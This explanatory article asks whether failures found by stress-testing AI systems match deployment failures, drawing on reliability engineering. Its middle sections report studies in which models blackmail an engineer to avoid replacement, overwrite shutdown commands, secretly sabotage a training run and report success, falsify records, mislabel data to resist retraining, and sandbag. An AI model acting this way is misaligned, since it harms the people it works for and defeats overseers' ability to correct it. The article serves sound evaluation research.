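# Do failures found by stress testing AI systems match the failures that occur in deployment?

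## What does it mean for a test failure to match a deployment failure?

A stress test deliberately puts an AI system in conditions that are harsher, rarer or more likely to cause failure than its ordinary use. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, run many such tests before releasing a model because serious failures are too rare to find reliably in ordinary use. They give the model hostile users, broken tools, or a simulated office where it could gain by cheating. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A tester who checks a million ordinary conversations will probably miss it. A stress test may produce it in an afternoon, but the tester must then work out whether the same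 failure will occur among real users, how often, and whether it will have the same cause.

### The terms

Suppose an online furniture shop runs an AI agent to answer customers' messages. The agent can look up orders, and it can issue refunds by calling a refund tool, a separate program that returns a confirmation or an error. Occasionally, the agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when it has not. The example is invented but plausible. When Williams and colleagues ran an automated grader over real ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's model GPT-5.4, the grader flagged "misrepresenting work completion" in 259.1 of every 100,000 responses and "lying about tools" in 206.8. These figures are prevalences, which measure how often a failure occurs in ordinary use.

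The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs and situations that occur when a system is in use, each with its frequency. For the shop's agent, it includes many questions about delivery dates, a fair number of refund requests, and a few conversations in which the refund tool is down. Statisticians include even these rare cases. A volume from the National Academies Press describes the population for software testing as all possible scenarios of use, including exceptional ones, each at its true frequency. In practice, people measure only part of this distribution. The ChatGPT figures above, for instance, leave out business customers and conversations with attached files. The mix also changes with the seasons and with every new feature, so a prevalence figure applies only to particular traffic at a particular time.

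Engineers also distinguish between a failure's mode and its mechanism. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *failure mode* (2015) as the manner in which failure occurs and *failure mechanism* (2015) as the process that leads to failure, which may be physical, chemical or logical. (The commission has since marked both entries obsolete, but the distinction is still useful.) One mode can have several mechanisms. In GlobalSpec's *Failure Analysis of Engineering Materials*, an open circuit in a chip may come from a manufacturing error that left out a connection, or from corrosion triggered by moisture. The agent's false confirmation is also a mode, and the customer would read the same sentence whichever mechanism produced it. The refund tool might have timed out, and the model wrote its reply as though a confirmation had arrived. Or the model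 might never have called the tool, because the conversation had already treated the refund as settled forty messages earlier.

The boundaries between failure modes are partly a choice. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, allow several rules for drawing them. A developer can use a fixed list of categories, count two failures as the same when they are similar enough, or count a failure as new only if the repairs already in place would not deal with it. For their experiment, they had a language model describe the failures in 5,001 real coding sessions and then clustered the descriptions into 538 modes. A coarser clustering would have given fewer modes and made any test appear to agree more with any deployment, because a mode as broad as "the agent said something false" will match almost anything. The repair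 rule is stricter and comes close to sorting failures by mechanism, since a repair usually acts on a cause.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used "stress test" to mean an evaluation that probes a model on specially designed inputs. They were concerned that models with equal scores on an ordinary test can perform differently elsewhere. In one experiment, they built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from genetic data, all about equally accurate on British people. A model's performance on the British test set was only weakly related to its performance on a "non-British" one (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Their usage is broader than the one here because it also covers splitting an ordinary test set by subgroup, which doesn't make the test conditions harsher.

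### The failure rate in use

One formula connects a test with a deployment. Write *d(s)* for the share of ordinary use that situation *s* makes up, and *f(s)* for the chance that the system fails when it is in that situation. Then the failure rate in use is

$$p = \sum_s d(s)\,f(s).$$

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) describes the same two quantities in words: the tester must estimate how often and how far the real world departs from the conditions the designers planned for, and how well the AI performs when it does.

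For the shop, three situations will do. In 89.8% of conversations nobody asks for a refund, and the agent has no occasion to confirm one. In 10% a customer asks and the tool works; the agent then gives a false confirmation once in 2,000 times. In the remaining 0.2% the tool times out, and a false confirmation follows once in 10. So

$$p = 0.898 \times 0 + 0.10 \times 0.0005 + 0.002 \times 0.10 = 0.00025,$$

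or 25 per 100,000 conversations. Four fifths of these failures come from a situation that makes up one five-hundredth of the traffic, which is a fair argument for testing that situation on purpose.

Suppose a tester now makes the refund tool time out in every conversation. False confirmations rise to 10,000 per 100,000, which is 400 times the prevalence, although the agent responds to each timeout exactly as it does in the shop. The test has changed only the mix *d(s)*. A tester who knows both mixes can sometimes reweight the results, but here that would recover only the 20 per 100,000 that timeouts cause, because the test contained no refund request with a working tool.

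Testers usually do more than break tools. Suppose the customer in the test also threatens a lawsuit, and the agent's instructions mention that the shop will replace the agent if complaints rise. Suppose this raises the chance of a false confirmation during a timeout from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10. The test has then changed *f(s)* as well, so counting timeouts in the shop's logs will not recover the original 1 in 10.

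"Timeout plus lawsuit plus threat of replacement" can be counted as another situation with its own share of traffic, and *f(s)* never changes if situations are described finely enough. But the finest description includes everything the model receives, including any signs that might reveal the test. When described in that much detail, most invented situations have a share of ordinary use that is zero or that nobody can estimate.

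The chance of failure can also shift unintentionally. Williams and colleagues took the openings of real conversations with GPT-5.4 and had the same model write the next response again, outside the live product. Because the conversations were real, the mix of situations was roughly right. Some estimated failure rates were still wrong because the replay's software environment, including its tools, behaved slightly differently from the live one. These mismatches were the main source of the study's largest errors.

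### Four kinds of match

The weakest kind of match is **existence**, which means that the failure the test produced also occurs, at some rate, in ordinary use. One false confirmation in the shop's logs is enough to prove existence, but a log with none is much weaker evidence that the failure never occurs. Suppose that in a different stress test, a message with hidden instructions gets the agent to reveal another customer's address 30% of the time, and that one real conversation in a million contains such an attack. The prevalence is then 0.03 per 100,000 conversations, and a log of two million conversations would more likely than not contain no cases.

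A match in existence can also fail in the opposite direction, when users run into a failure that no test produced. One example is what OpenAI's researchers call calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues therefore check after each release whether any important class of misbehaviour was missing from their pre-release list. Li and colleagues quantify the risk of such gaps by bounding the probability that the next response will contain a failure mode that testing has not yet found.

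A match in **order** asks more. Tests should rank failure types, or models, as deployment ranks them. The shop's two failures both exist in use, yet the stress tests put the leaked address (30%) well ahead of the false confirmation (10%), while in use the false confirmation is more than 800 times as common. Rankings of models can go wrong just as easily. The shop is considering two replacements for its current model, and the stress test consists of timeouts only:

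| Model | False confirmations when the tool times out (the stress test) | False confirmations when the tool works | Rate in use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10% | 0.05% | 25 |
| Candidate A | 5% | 0.05% | 15 |
| Candidate B | 2% | 0.25% | 29 |

Candidate B does best of the three on the stress test but worst in the shop, because it fails more often in the common situation that the test left out. A shop that had compared only the current model with Candidate A would have ranked them correctly, and might have concluded that its test was sound.

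That pair also shows that a test can get the order right and the **rate** wrong. A match in rate means that the test, perhaps after some conversion, gives the right frequency. The raw stress results of 10% and 5% are hundreds of times too high. They also overstate the relative difference, since false confirmations halve in the test but fall by only 40% in use. Williams and colleagues mostly express such errors as a factor, the larger rate divided by the smaller, so predicting 5 per 100,000 when the truth is 25 is a fivefold error, as is the reverse. They do this because a large factor in either direction changes how much harm a developer should expect, even where the difference in percentage points is tiny.

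Finally, test and deployment failures can match in **mechanism**, meaning that the same cause produces both. Suppose the shop does its conversion well, forecasts 25 false confirmations per 100,000, and later counts 25. In the test, nearly all of them followed timeouts. Before the count, the supplier made the refund tool reliable, and the shop began to take longer, more complicated complaints, in which the model often confirms a refund without calling the tool. The two totals therefore agree only by luck. If the shop now requires the agent to retry after a timeout, the failure will disappear from the stress test but remain just as frequent among customers. Harsh test conditions make such accidental agreement more likely because they can trigger a mechanism that rarely operates in ordinary use.

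A stronger kind of match does not always include the weaker ones. Correct rates for every model and failure type do imply the correct order, as Williams and colleagues note of their own measures. They check for missing categories, then for the direction in which each failure rate moves from one model to the next, and then for the rate itself, which they call the most ambitious. But a test can reproduce the mechanism of a failure and still get its rate wrong. In the plain timeout test, the cause is exactly the one at work in the shop, yet the rate is wrong by a factor of 400. Mechanism is still the strongest match, because someone who knows the cause may be able to work out the new rate when the traffic, the tools or the model change. A rate that agrees for the wrong reason stops agreeing as soon as any of these change.

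### Repairs and releases

How strong a match a developer needs depends on what the developer is about to do. Existence is enough to justify a repair. If the agent can be made to confirm a refund that never happened, and timeouts do happen, the shop has good reason to fix the behaviour without first finding out whether it affects 25 customers in 100,000 or 2. To choose between two models it needs the order as well. The decision whether to release a model at all, if it rests on expected harm, needs rates:

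$$H = N \sum_m p_m\,h_m,$$

where *N* is the number of responses, *p<sub>m</sub>* the prevalence of failure mode *m*, and *h<sub>m</sub>* the average harm that one such failure does. With a million conversations a month and a cost of £40 for each false confirmation, the shop should expect to lose £10,000 a month. If it put the stress-test figure of 10% in place of the prevalence, it would expect to lose £4 million and would never switch the agent on. Li and colleagues divide the matter in much the same way. A developer can meet a known failure mode with a fix or a contingency plan, but the decision to stop testing and deploy turns on a probability.

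Software engineers were debating this in the 1990s. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes "debug testing", which looks for defects in order to remove them, from "operational testing", which assesses how reliable the software already is. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) explains that debug testers pick cases they think likely to cause a failure, while operational testers pick cases according to their probability of occurring in actual use. Both papers judge a testing method by the reliability of the resulting program, and by that standard, how much a repair helps depends on how often the fault causes failures. Fixing the leaked address removes 0.03 failures per 100,000 from the shop's total, while fixing the timeouts removes 20. A method that finds many rare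 faults can therefore leave customers with a less reliable program than one that finds a single common fault. But reliability counts every failure equally, and a shop that considers a leaked address a thousand times as harmful as a late refund would be right to fix the leak first.

When the potential harm is very grave, a single failure may matter more than any failure rate. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe the approach of the AI company Google DeepMind, in which a red team (people whose job is to attack a system) picks an assumption that a safety argument depends on and searches for any deployment situation in which it fails. The red team may get unrealistic advantages, so that the test is harder than anything the system is expected to face. One counterexample is enough to show that the assumption does not hold everywhere.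 The paper acknowledges that such tests are better at establishing vulnerabilities than guarantees. It adds that, for misuse, current red teaming can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research. A developer who finds a counterexample can repair the model or hold it back without knowing any frequencies, but releasing it anyway requires arguing that the situation will almost never arise or that the harm will be small when it does, which again requires estimating *d(s)*, *f(s)* and *h<sub>m</sub>*.

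## How does testing outside ordinary conditions reveal failures?

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a random sample of 1 million. If each conversation fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* of them contain at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np},$$

which here comes to 9.5%. To raise it to 95%, the tester needs about 30 million conversations. A clean sample of a million is worth something, but it supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true figure. Somebody also has to spot the failure. An automated grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would raise about 100 false alarms in that sample, and nine times out of ten there would be no real failure to find. Meanwhile, a service with 50 million conversations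 a day would produce about five such failures daily.

Suppose that all of these failures come from one situation, which occurs in one conversation in a million, and that the system fails in one in 10 of those conversations. A tester who sets up that situation directly has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 29 runs. The runs measure *f(s)*, the chance of failure in the situation, but not *d(s)*, the situation's share of ordinary use. The tester must also first think of the situation or have some way of finding it.

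### Hard prompts and automated search

Replaying old failures is the stress test that takes the least work. A developer collects conversations in which an earlier model failed, runs a new model on them and counts how often it fails. The test differs from ordinary use only in its mix of situations. Because the prompts came from real users, a failure is good evidence that the new model will sometimes fail in use too, provided that the replay resembles the live product.

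Rerunning logged failures can make an unchanged agent look better, though. Suppose the furniture shop has logged 100 false refund confirmations. About 80 followed a timeout, where the agent fails once in 10 times, and about 20 came from conversations with a working tool, where it fails once in 2,000. If the shop reruns the same agent on all 100 conversations, timeouts included, it should expect about eight failures, even though the agent has not improved. The shop picked these conversations because they had gone wrong, and much of that was chance. A replacement model that fails on eight of the 100 may therefore be no better than the old one, and the shop will notice this only if it reruns the old model too.

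In automated search, a program proposes many prompts, scores the responses, and varies the prompts that came closest to causing a failure. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) notes that people can also do this by hand, and other language models can do it too. Developers then retrain the system on the prompts that caused failures and repeat the search. The usual measurements are the share of attempts that succeed and the effort needed for a first success. Both depend on the searcher as well as the system, so the same model can look worse when the searcher has better tools. Shah and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which highlighting the most influential words in a text could cut the time needed to find a failing input by 35%.

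A search looks for the largest *f(s)* and ignores *d(s)*. A positive result shows that a failing input exists, but whether anyone will type it depends on who uses the system. Among the shop's ordinary customers, a strange string of text may make up effectively none of the traffic. But hostile users run their own searches, and once one of them publishes an input that works, its share of traffic can jump overnight, so past logs are a poor guide to how often such inputs will occur.

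### Broken tools and conflicting instructions

A tester can also keep the user's request the same and change the conditions around it, for example by making the refund tool time out, removing a file, or adding an instruction that contradicts another. The tester then compares how often the system fails with the fault and in otherwise identical runs without it. If it fails more often with the fault, the fault is the cause. Unlike most other kinds of stress, tool faults usually appear in ordinary logs, so the developer can count how often they occur.

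Results from conflicting instructions are harder to interpret. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, discuss an experiment in which models solving a series of maths problems were told to shut themselves down. Some of them overwrote the shutdown command. Because the models could not follow both instructions, this may not show resistance to human control. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story, in which a model must recommend dessert A but also learns that dessert B is better. If the model wavers just as often there, the original result reflects how it handles contradictions in general, not how it responds to shutdown in particular. The harmless version would have to match the original closely, since models sometimes overwrote the command even when explicitly told not to.

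### The blackmail scenario

Constructed scenarios are the tests furthest from ordinary use. The tester invents a situation that gives the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, runs it many times, and counts the runs in which the model misbehaves. The aim is to measure propensity, which Summerfield and colleagues define as the tendency to attempt an act, as distinct from the capability to carry it out.

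The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published in June 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Agentic misalignment* (2025), the researchers placed 16 leading language models in fictional companies and gave each a harmless business goal, sometimes one as vague as serving American interests. The models could send emails and had access to sensitive but invented information. In some experiments, the company then took a new direction that conflicted with the goal. In the blackmail version, a model facing shutdown learned from the company's email that an employee was having an affair, which it could use to threaten him. Every model misbehaved in at least one way. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's later post about its attempts to fix the problem.

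An earlier version of the test shows how much such a figure depends on the set-up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4 and a sister model, describes a scenario in which emails implied that a new system would soon replace Opus 4 and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model's instructions also told it to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long term. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, and more often when they implied that it did not.

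Quartz reports from the same document that Anthropic designed the situation so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reports that Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical actions, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when the company allowed a wider range of actions. The 84% is therefore a value of *f(s)* for a situation with only two options, fewer than a person or program with an email account normally has.

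The full technical version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to a gap in safety training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. The authors conclude that when a test gave the model tools and put it in an office crisis, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text and continued the prompt as though it were the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude, though the rate was still high when it was.

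The two parts of this explanation apply differently to deployment. The missing safety training would affect any work with tools, including the shop's refunds. The pull towards a dramatic story would matter mainly when a real situation resembled one, and a customer's question about a late sofa seldom does.

### New scenarios for 2026 models

According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. The company trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, so their clean results mean less. Other scenarios still produce failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models from six companies in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They wrote scenarios and ran them with Petri, a program in which one AI model simulates the people and tools the tested model interacts with. They read the transcripts and revised the scenarios until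 something interesting happened. Then they stopped changing each scenario, ran it 20 times per model and had another model, GPT-5.5, classify the outcomes.

In the first scenario, a research agent at an AI company objects to a training experiment, and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one of these, it disabled the crucial step of the training run and then reported success. In the second scenario, the founder of a failing start-up asks an agent to tidy up records that show a suspicious payment to himself. In the third, an agent finds that its employer is publishing a misleading safety result. The table gives Lynch and colleagues' counts for eight of the models.

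| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Falsified the founder's records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
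| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The ranking of the models changes from column to column. DeepSeek V4 never secretly sabotaged the experiment but always falsified the records. This can happen because a model that does whatever its user asks will do well in the first scenario and badly in the second. A single scenario therefore cannot rank models by how safe they are in general.

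These figures also don't settle how the models rank within one scenario. By the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, a model that fails in none of 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 16%. They also warn that they revised the scenarios against particular models, so a low count may only mean that nobody found the version in which that model would fail. They describe the failures as early warning signs and state that none of them is a real-world incident. In their view, how much a transcript should change anyone's view of deployment depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

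### Contrived choices and missing controls

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare research on scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers reported remarkable signing until one of them, Herb Terrace, reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

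A scenario can prompt a model to blackmail someone by making blackmail the obvious next step in the story. Summerfield and colleagues point out that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary materials, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They accept that the result shows models can produce harmful behaviour, but argue that it reveals little about how inclined models are to do so or how often it happens in the real world, because nobody knows whether the model would have done the same in a less contrived situation. The earlier test of Opus 4 supports their argument, since the model behaved differently when it had other options.

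Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies of scheming lack proper controls. Reporting only the percentage of runs in which a model misbehaved compares it with a perfect model, but random variation alone should cause some deviation from perfection. A study can also use the wrong control. In an experiment on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and its answers got worse. They observe that a model that simply follows instructions would also do this.

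One of the 2026 experiments answers several of these objections. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether Sonnet had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied a single sentence about what would happen to the labels. When told that developers would use the "non-compliant" transcripts to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When told that developers would train against the "compliant" transcripts instead, it did so in 16.7%, and with no such sentence, in 27.8%. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence reduced wrong labels from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have changed the labels.

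The experiment also addresses the lack of alternatives. When Lynch and colleagues added an explicit option to decline, the Claude models used it most of the time, but several still gave wrong labels, in anywhere from 4.4% of calls (Mythos Preview) to 26.7% (Sonnet 4.6). When the consequence was reversed, no Claude model gave wrong labels in more than 3.3% of calls. This comparison is much better evidence about a cause than the blackmail rate is, but no better evidence about prevalence, because the researchers chose transcripts about AI welfare and mass surveillance, subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important.

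Researchers who build such scenarios can reply that they never meant to measure prevalence. Summerfield and colleagues quote one study in which a model managing a share portfolio traded on an insider tip and then lied about it to its manager. The researchers who ran it say they draw no conclusion about how likely the behaviour is in practice, and they call their example "an existence proof". The reply is fair, but the example shows only that *f(s)* is above zero for some situation that somebody could write down. For the failure to occur in ordinary use, *d(s)* must also be above zero for that situation, and the scenario provides no evidence of that.

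Summerfield and colleagues argue that even a worst case has to be replicable before it is very informative. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out, for example, may be cheating or may have made a mistake. The blackmail result partly meets this standard, because the model made the threat in 84% of runs, which is too often to be a fluke. But those runs all used the same story, and more runs of it would not show whether the behaviour persists when the company, secret, wording and available options change.

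### Why finding nothing proves less

Stress tests are better at showing that a vulnerability exists than at guaranteeing that none does, because a guarantee has to hold in every situation. Shah and colleagues give the example of assuming that a common method of training models on human feedback will make them honest. Because this assumption isn't limited to particular deployments, one dishonest answer refutes it. If testers find no dishonest answers, they have shown only that the model was honest in the cases they tested, and an attack nobody has thought of yet might still succeed.

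The difference can be put into numbers. Let *π* be the probability, before testing, that a system has a certain flaw, and *q* the probability that the test will find the flaw if it is there. After a test that finds nothing, the probability of the flaw is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-q)}{1-\pi q}.$$

If *π* is 50%, a negative result from a test that catches nine flaws in ten lowers the probability of a flaw to 9%, while a negative result from a test that catches three in ten lowers it only to 41%. A positive result from either test raises it to 100%, provided that the grader has classified the failure correctly. So a tester can trust a positive result without knowing *q*, but needs *q*, which is usually unknown, to interpret a negative one.

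Testing can be much less likely to find a flaw than the testers think. In early 2018, several papers proposed defences meant to protect image classifiers from deliberately misleading inputs. Shah and colleagues recount that, within months, other researchers had designed stronger attacks that completely defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the seventh. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A tester who never mentioned that year would have had almost no chance of finding the flaw, however many prompts they tried. Testing is also less likely to find flaws when a model recognises a test and behaves better during it, and O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that such recognition is becoming more common.

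More rounds of testing do not remove the difficulty. *Security practices in AI development* concludes that even several cycles of attack and retraining cannot provide dependable guarantees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that red teams are effective at finding vulnerabilities but sometimes miss them, and that their work is particularly hard where several AI systems interact. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues on similar grounds that high confidence in a system requires a positive case for its safety, with quantifiable guarantees. Random sampling offers a modest guarantee of this kind. If a million conversations drawn at random from ordinary use contain no failures, testers can put an upper limit of about 3 in a million on the failure rate for that traffic. They cannot infer such a limit from a million failure-free prompts produced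 by an automated search, because the search does not choose prompts in proportion to how often they occur in ordinary use.

Giving red teams unrealistic advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, is one way to raise *q*. Testers can also try to measure *q* by planting a flaw and seeing who finds it. Shah and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which one group trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective, and other teams had to discover what it was. Several teams succeeded, but the one team without access to the training data failed. The exercise gives a rough estimate of *q* for one planted flaw and a few teams. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find, and testers cannot plant a failure that no one has imagined.

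## When does an accelerated test predict failures in service?

Manufacturers also have to predict failures that they cannot wait for. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) mentions a communications satellite whose builders may have only eight months to test parts that must then work for 10 or 15 years. Few or none of the parts would fail in eight months of normal use. In an accelerated test, engineers therefore run the parts more often than usual, or in harsher conditions, and record when each one fails. They then use a mathematical model to estimate how long the parts would last in ordinary service. A constructed scenario for an AI system ends with a count of failures under stress, without a prediction for ordinary use.

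### Raising the use rate

The simplest method is to run a product more often than its owner would, which suits products that stand idle most of the time. Half of the bearings in a certain washing machine fail within 12 years if the owner runs eight loads a week. At 16 loads a day, or 112 a week, half fail within about 10 months. The acceleration factor is 112/8 = 14. An engineer can calculate this without knowing why the bearings wear out. The calculation assumes only that a bearing lasts for the same number of loads regardless of the time between them.

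Escobar and Meeker explain several ways that assumption can fail. A toaster that never cools between slices gets hotter than it would in a kitchen. Some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test overstates how many copies they will last in normal use. A product may also deteriorate while idle. Suppose the washing machine's bearing rusts at the same rate whether or not the machine is running. Ten months of constant washing then produce 12 years' worth of wear but only 10 months' worth of rust. The acceleration factor is 14 for wear and 1 for rust, so a bearing that would rust through in its eighth year of service passes the test. *More pitfalls of accelerated tests* (Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos, 2013) lists ignoring idle time as a pitfall.

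### Raising the stress

A satellite part that already runs around the clock cannot run more often, so engineers raise the temperature, voltage or humidity instead. They then need to know how much faster the part fails in the new conditions. For heat, they often use a relationship that Svante Arrhenius discovered by observation in the late 1800s, which describes how the speed of a simple chemical reaction depends on temperature. It is useful because many products fail through slow chemical change, such as the gradual weakening of a glued joint. The acceleration factor is

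$$AF = \exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{stress}}}\right)\right].$$

Here *E* is the activation energy, roughly the energy needed to start the reaction, in electronvolts (eV). *T*<sub>use</sub> and *T*<sub>stress</sub> are the temperatures in service and in the test, in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). Boltzmann's constant, *k*, relates temperature to energy and is about 8.617 × 10<sup>−5</sup> eV per kelvin. Exp raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

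Take a mechanism with an activation energy of 0.7 eV in a component that runs at 55 °C in service and 125 °C in the test. The temperatures are 328.15 and 398.15 kelvin, so

$$AF = \exp\left[\frac{0.7}{8.617\times10^{-5}}\left(\frac{1}{328.15}-\frac{1}{398.15}\right)\right] \approx \exp(4.35) \approx 78.$$

A thousand hours in the test therefore age the component as much as 78,000 hours in service, which is nearly nine years.

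Because *E* is in the exponent, a small error in it can change the prediction greatly. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a glued power component that operates at 50 °C. Past experience suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. For a test at 120 °C, that range gives acceleration factors from 13 to 46, so 1,000 hours of testing could represent from 18 months to more than five years of service.

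Most real failures also involve several chemical steps, each with its own activation energy. The formula can still work if one slow step determines the rate of the whole process, but Escobar and Meeker warn that engineers can seldom verify this completely.

### When heat changes the main cause of failure

Now suppose the component can fail through two independent mechanisms, each at a constant rate. At 55 °C, mechanism A causes 1 failure per million hours and mechanism B causes 10. A has an activation energy of 0.7 eV and B only 0.2 eV, so heat speeds up A much more than B. The table gives the rates at four temperatures, rounded to whole numbers.

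| Temperature | Failures from A, per million hours | Failures from B, per million hours | A's share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 °C (service) | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 85 °C | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 105 °C | 26 | 25 | 51% |
| 125 °C | 78 | 35 | 69% |

Mechanism B causes 91% of the failures in service, but mechanism A causes 69% of those in the test at 125 °C. Both mechanisms occur in the test and in service, but their order of frequency is reversed.

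Converting the test result to a service rate can also introduce error. An engineer who tests only at 125 °C will see about 112 failures per million hours. If most of the failed parts show signs of A, the engineer may apply A's acceleration factor to all of them, divide 112 by 78, and predict 1.4 failures per million hours in service. The true rate is 11, so the conversion turns a figure about 10 times too high into one nearly eight times too low.

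Testing at several temperatures reduces the error but does not remove it. If the engineer tests at 85, 105 and 125 °C and fits a single Arrhenius line to the total failure rates, the prediction for 55 °C rises to about 6.7. The three totals do not lie exactly on one line. The apparent activation energy is 0.40 eV between 85 and 105 °C and 0.50 eV between 105 and 125 °C, which suggests that more than one mechanism is causing failures. But with only a few dozen failures at each temperature, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

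The engineer can correct this by opening up the failed parts, sorting the failures by cause, and fitting separate lines to A and B. The lines then extrapolate to 1 and 10 failures per million hours, apart from sampling error.

Escobar and Meeker report a real case in which the cause of failure changed. Engineers tested light-emitting diodes at six combinations of temperature and current, and a new failure mode appeared at the harshest one, 130 °C and 40 milliamps. The engineers initially included those results in their model, which then produced physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in ordinary use. The error would have been harder to notice if the estimates had been plausible.

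Meeker (2016), in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, draws a similar lesson from a test of high-voltage insulation. If engineers fail to recognise a new failure mode at the highest stress, their predictions will be too optimistic. The extra failures make the insulation's life seem to fall steeply as stress rises, so extending the fitted line back to ordinary stress gives too long a life.

### What a valid prediction needs

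An accelerated test predicts failures in service only if the same mechanism causes the failures in both. Escobar and Meeker put a version of this condition first in their guidelines, and they warn that high stress can cause failures that would never occur in ordinary use. Engineers have to examine the failed units to find out whether the mechanism is the same. If several mechanisms cause failures in service, each needs its own conversion from test to service, as A and B did.

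Engineers must also know how a product's life depends on stress for each failure mechanism. The best evidence comes from physics or chemistry, and the next best from long experience with similar products. Fitting a curve to the test data is not enough, because two curves can agree within the tested range and give different predictions beyond it. In one study of springs, researchers estimated the number of cycles by which a tenth of the springs would have failed. The estimate fell from 900 million to 84 million when they changed the assumed form of the relation between stroke (how far a spring moves) and life. The data favoured the higher figure but could not rule out the lower one.

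Engineers need at least three stress levels to check the relation between stress and life, because a single level doesn't show how life changes with stress and a straight line will pass through any two points. In a test of an electronic device meant to run at 10 °C, none of 30 units failed at that temperature, 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. The failures cover a fairly wide range of temperatures, and the units at 10 °C provide a rough check on the prediction. Meeker describes a less informative test, in which engineers ran 50 devices at each of five temperatures between 150 and 300 °C to predict life at 100 °C. Devices failed only at 250 and 300 °C, so the prediction depended heavily on results from at least 150 degrees above the service temperature.

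Even a well-planned test usually provides little information about conditions close to ordinary use, so Escobar and Meeker advise engineers not to extrapolate far. They quote Evans, another reliability specialist, who considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but thought much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination". By that standard, even the factor of 78 for mechanism A needs strong independent support.

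*Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (Meeker and Escobar, 1998) warned that the method's reliance on extrapolation raises serious concerns. The 2013 paper by Meeker and colleagues adds extreme extrapolation, too few recorded failure times and the testing of whole systems to the list of pitfalls. Whole systems are harder to test this way because their many parts can fail in different ways, and a stress that barely affects one part may destroy another.

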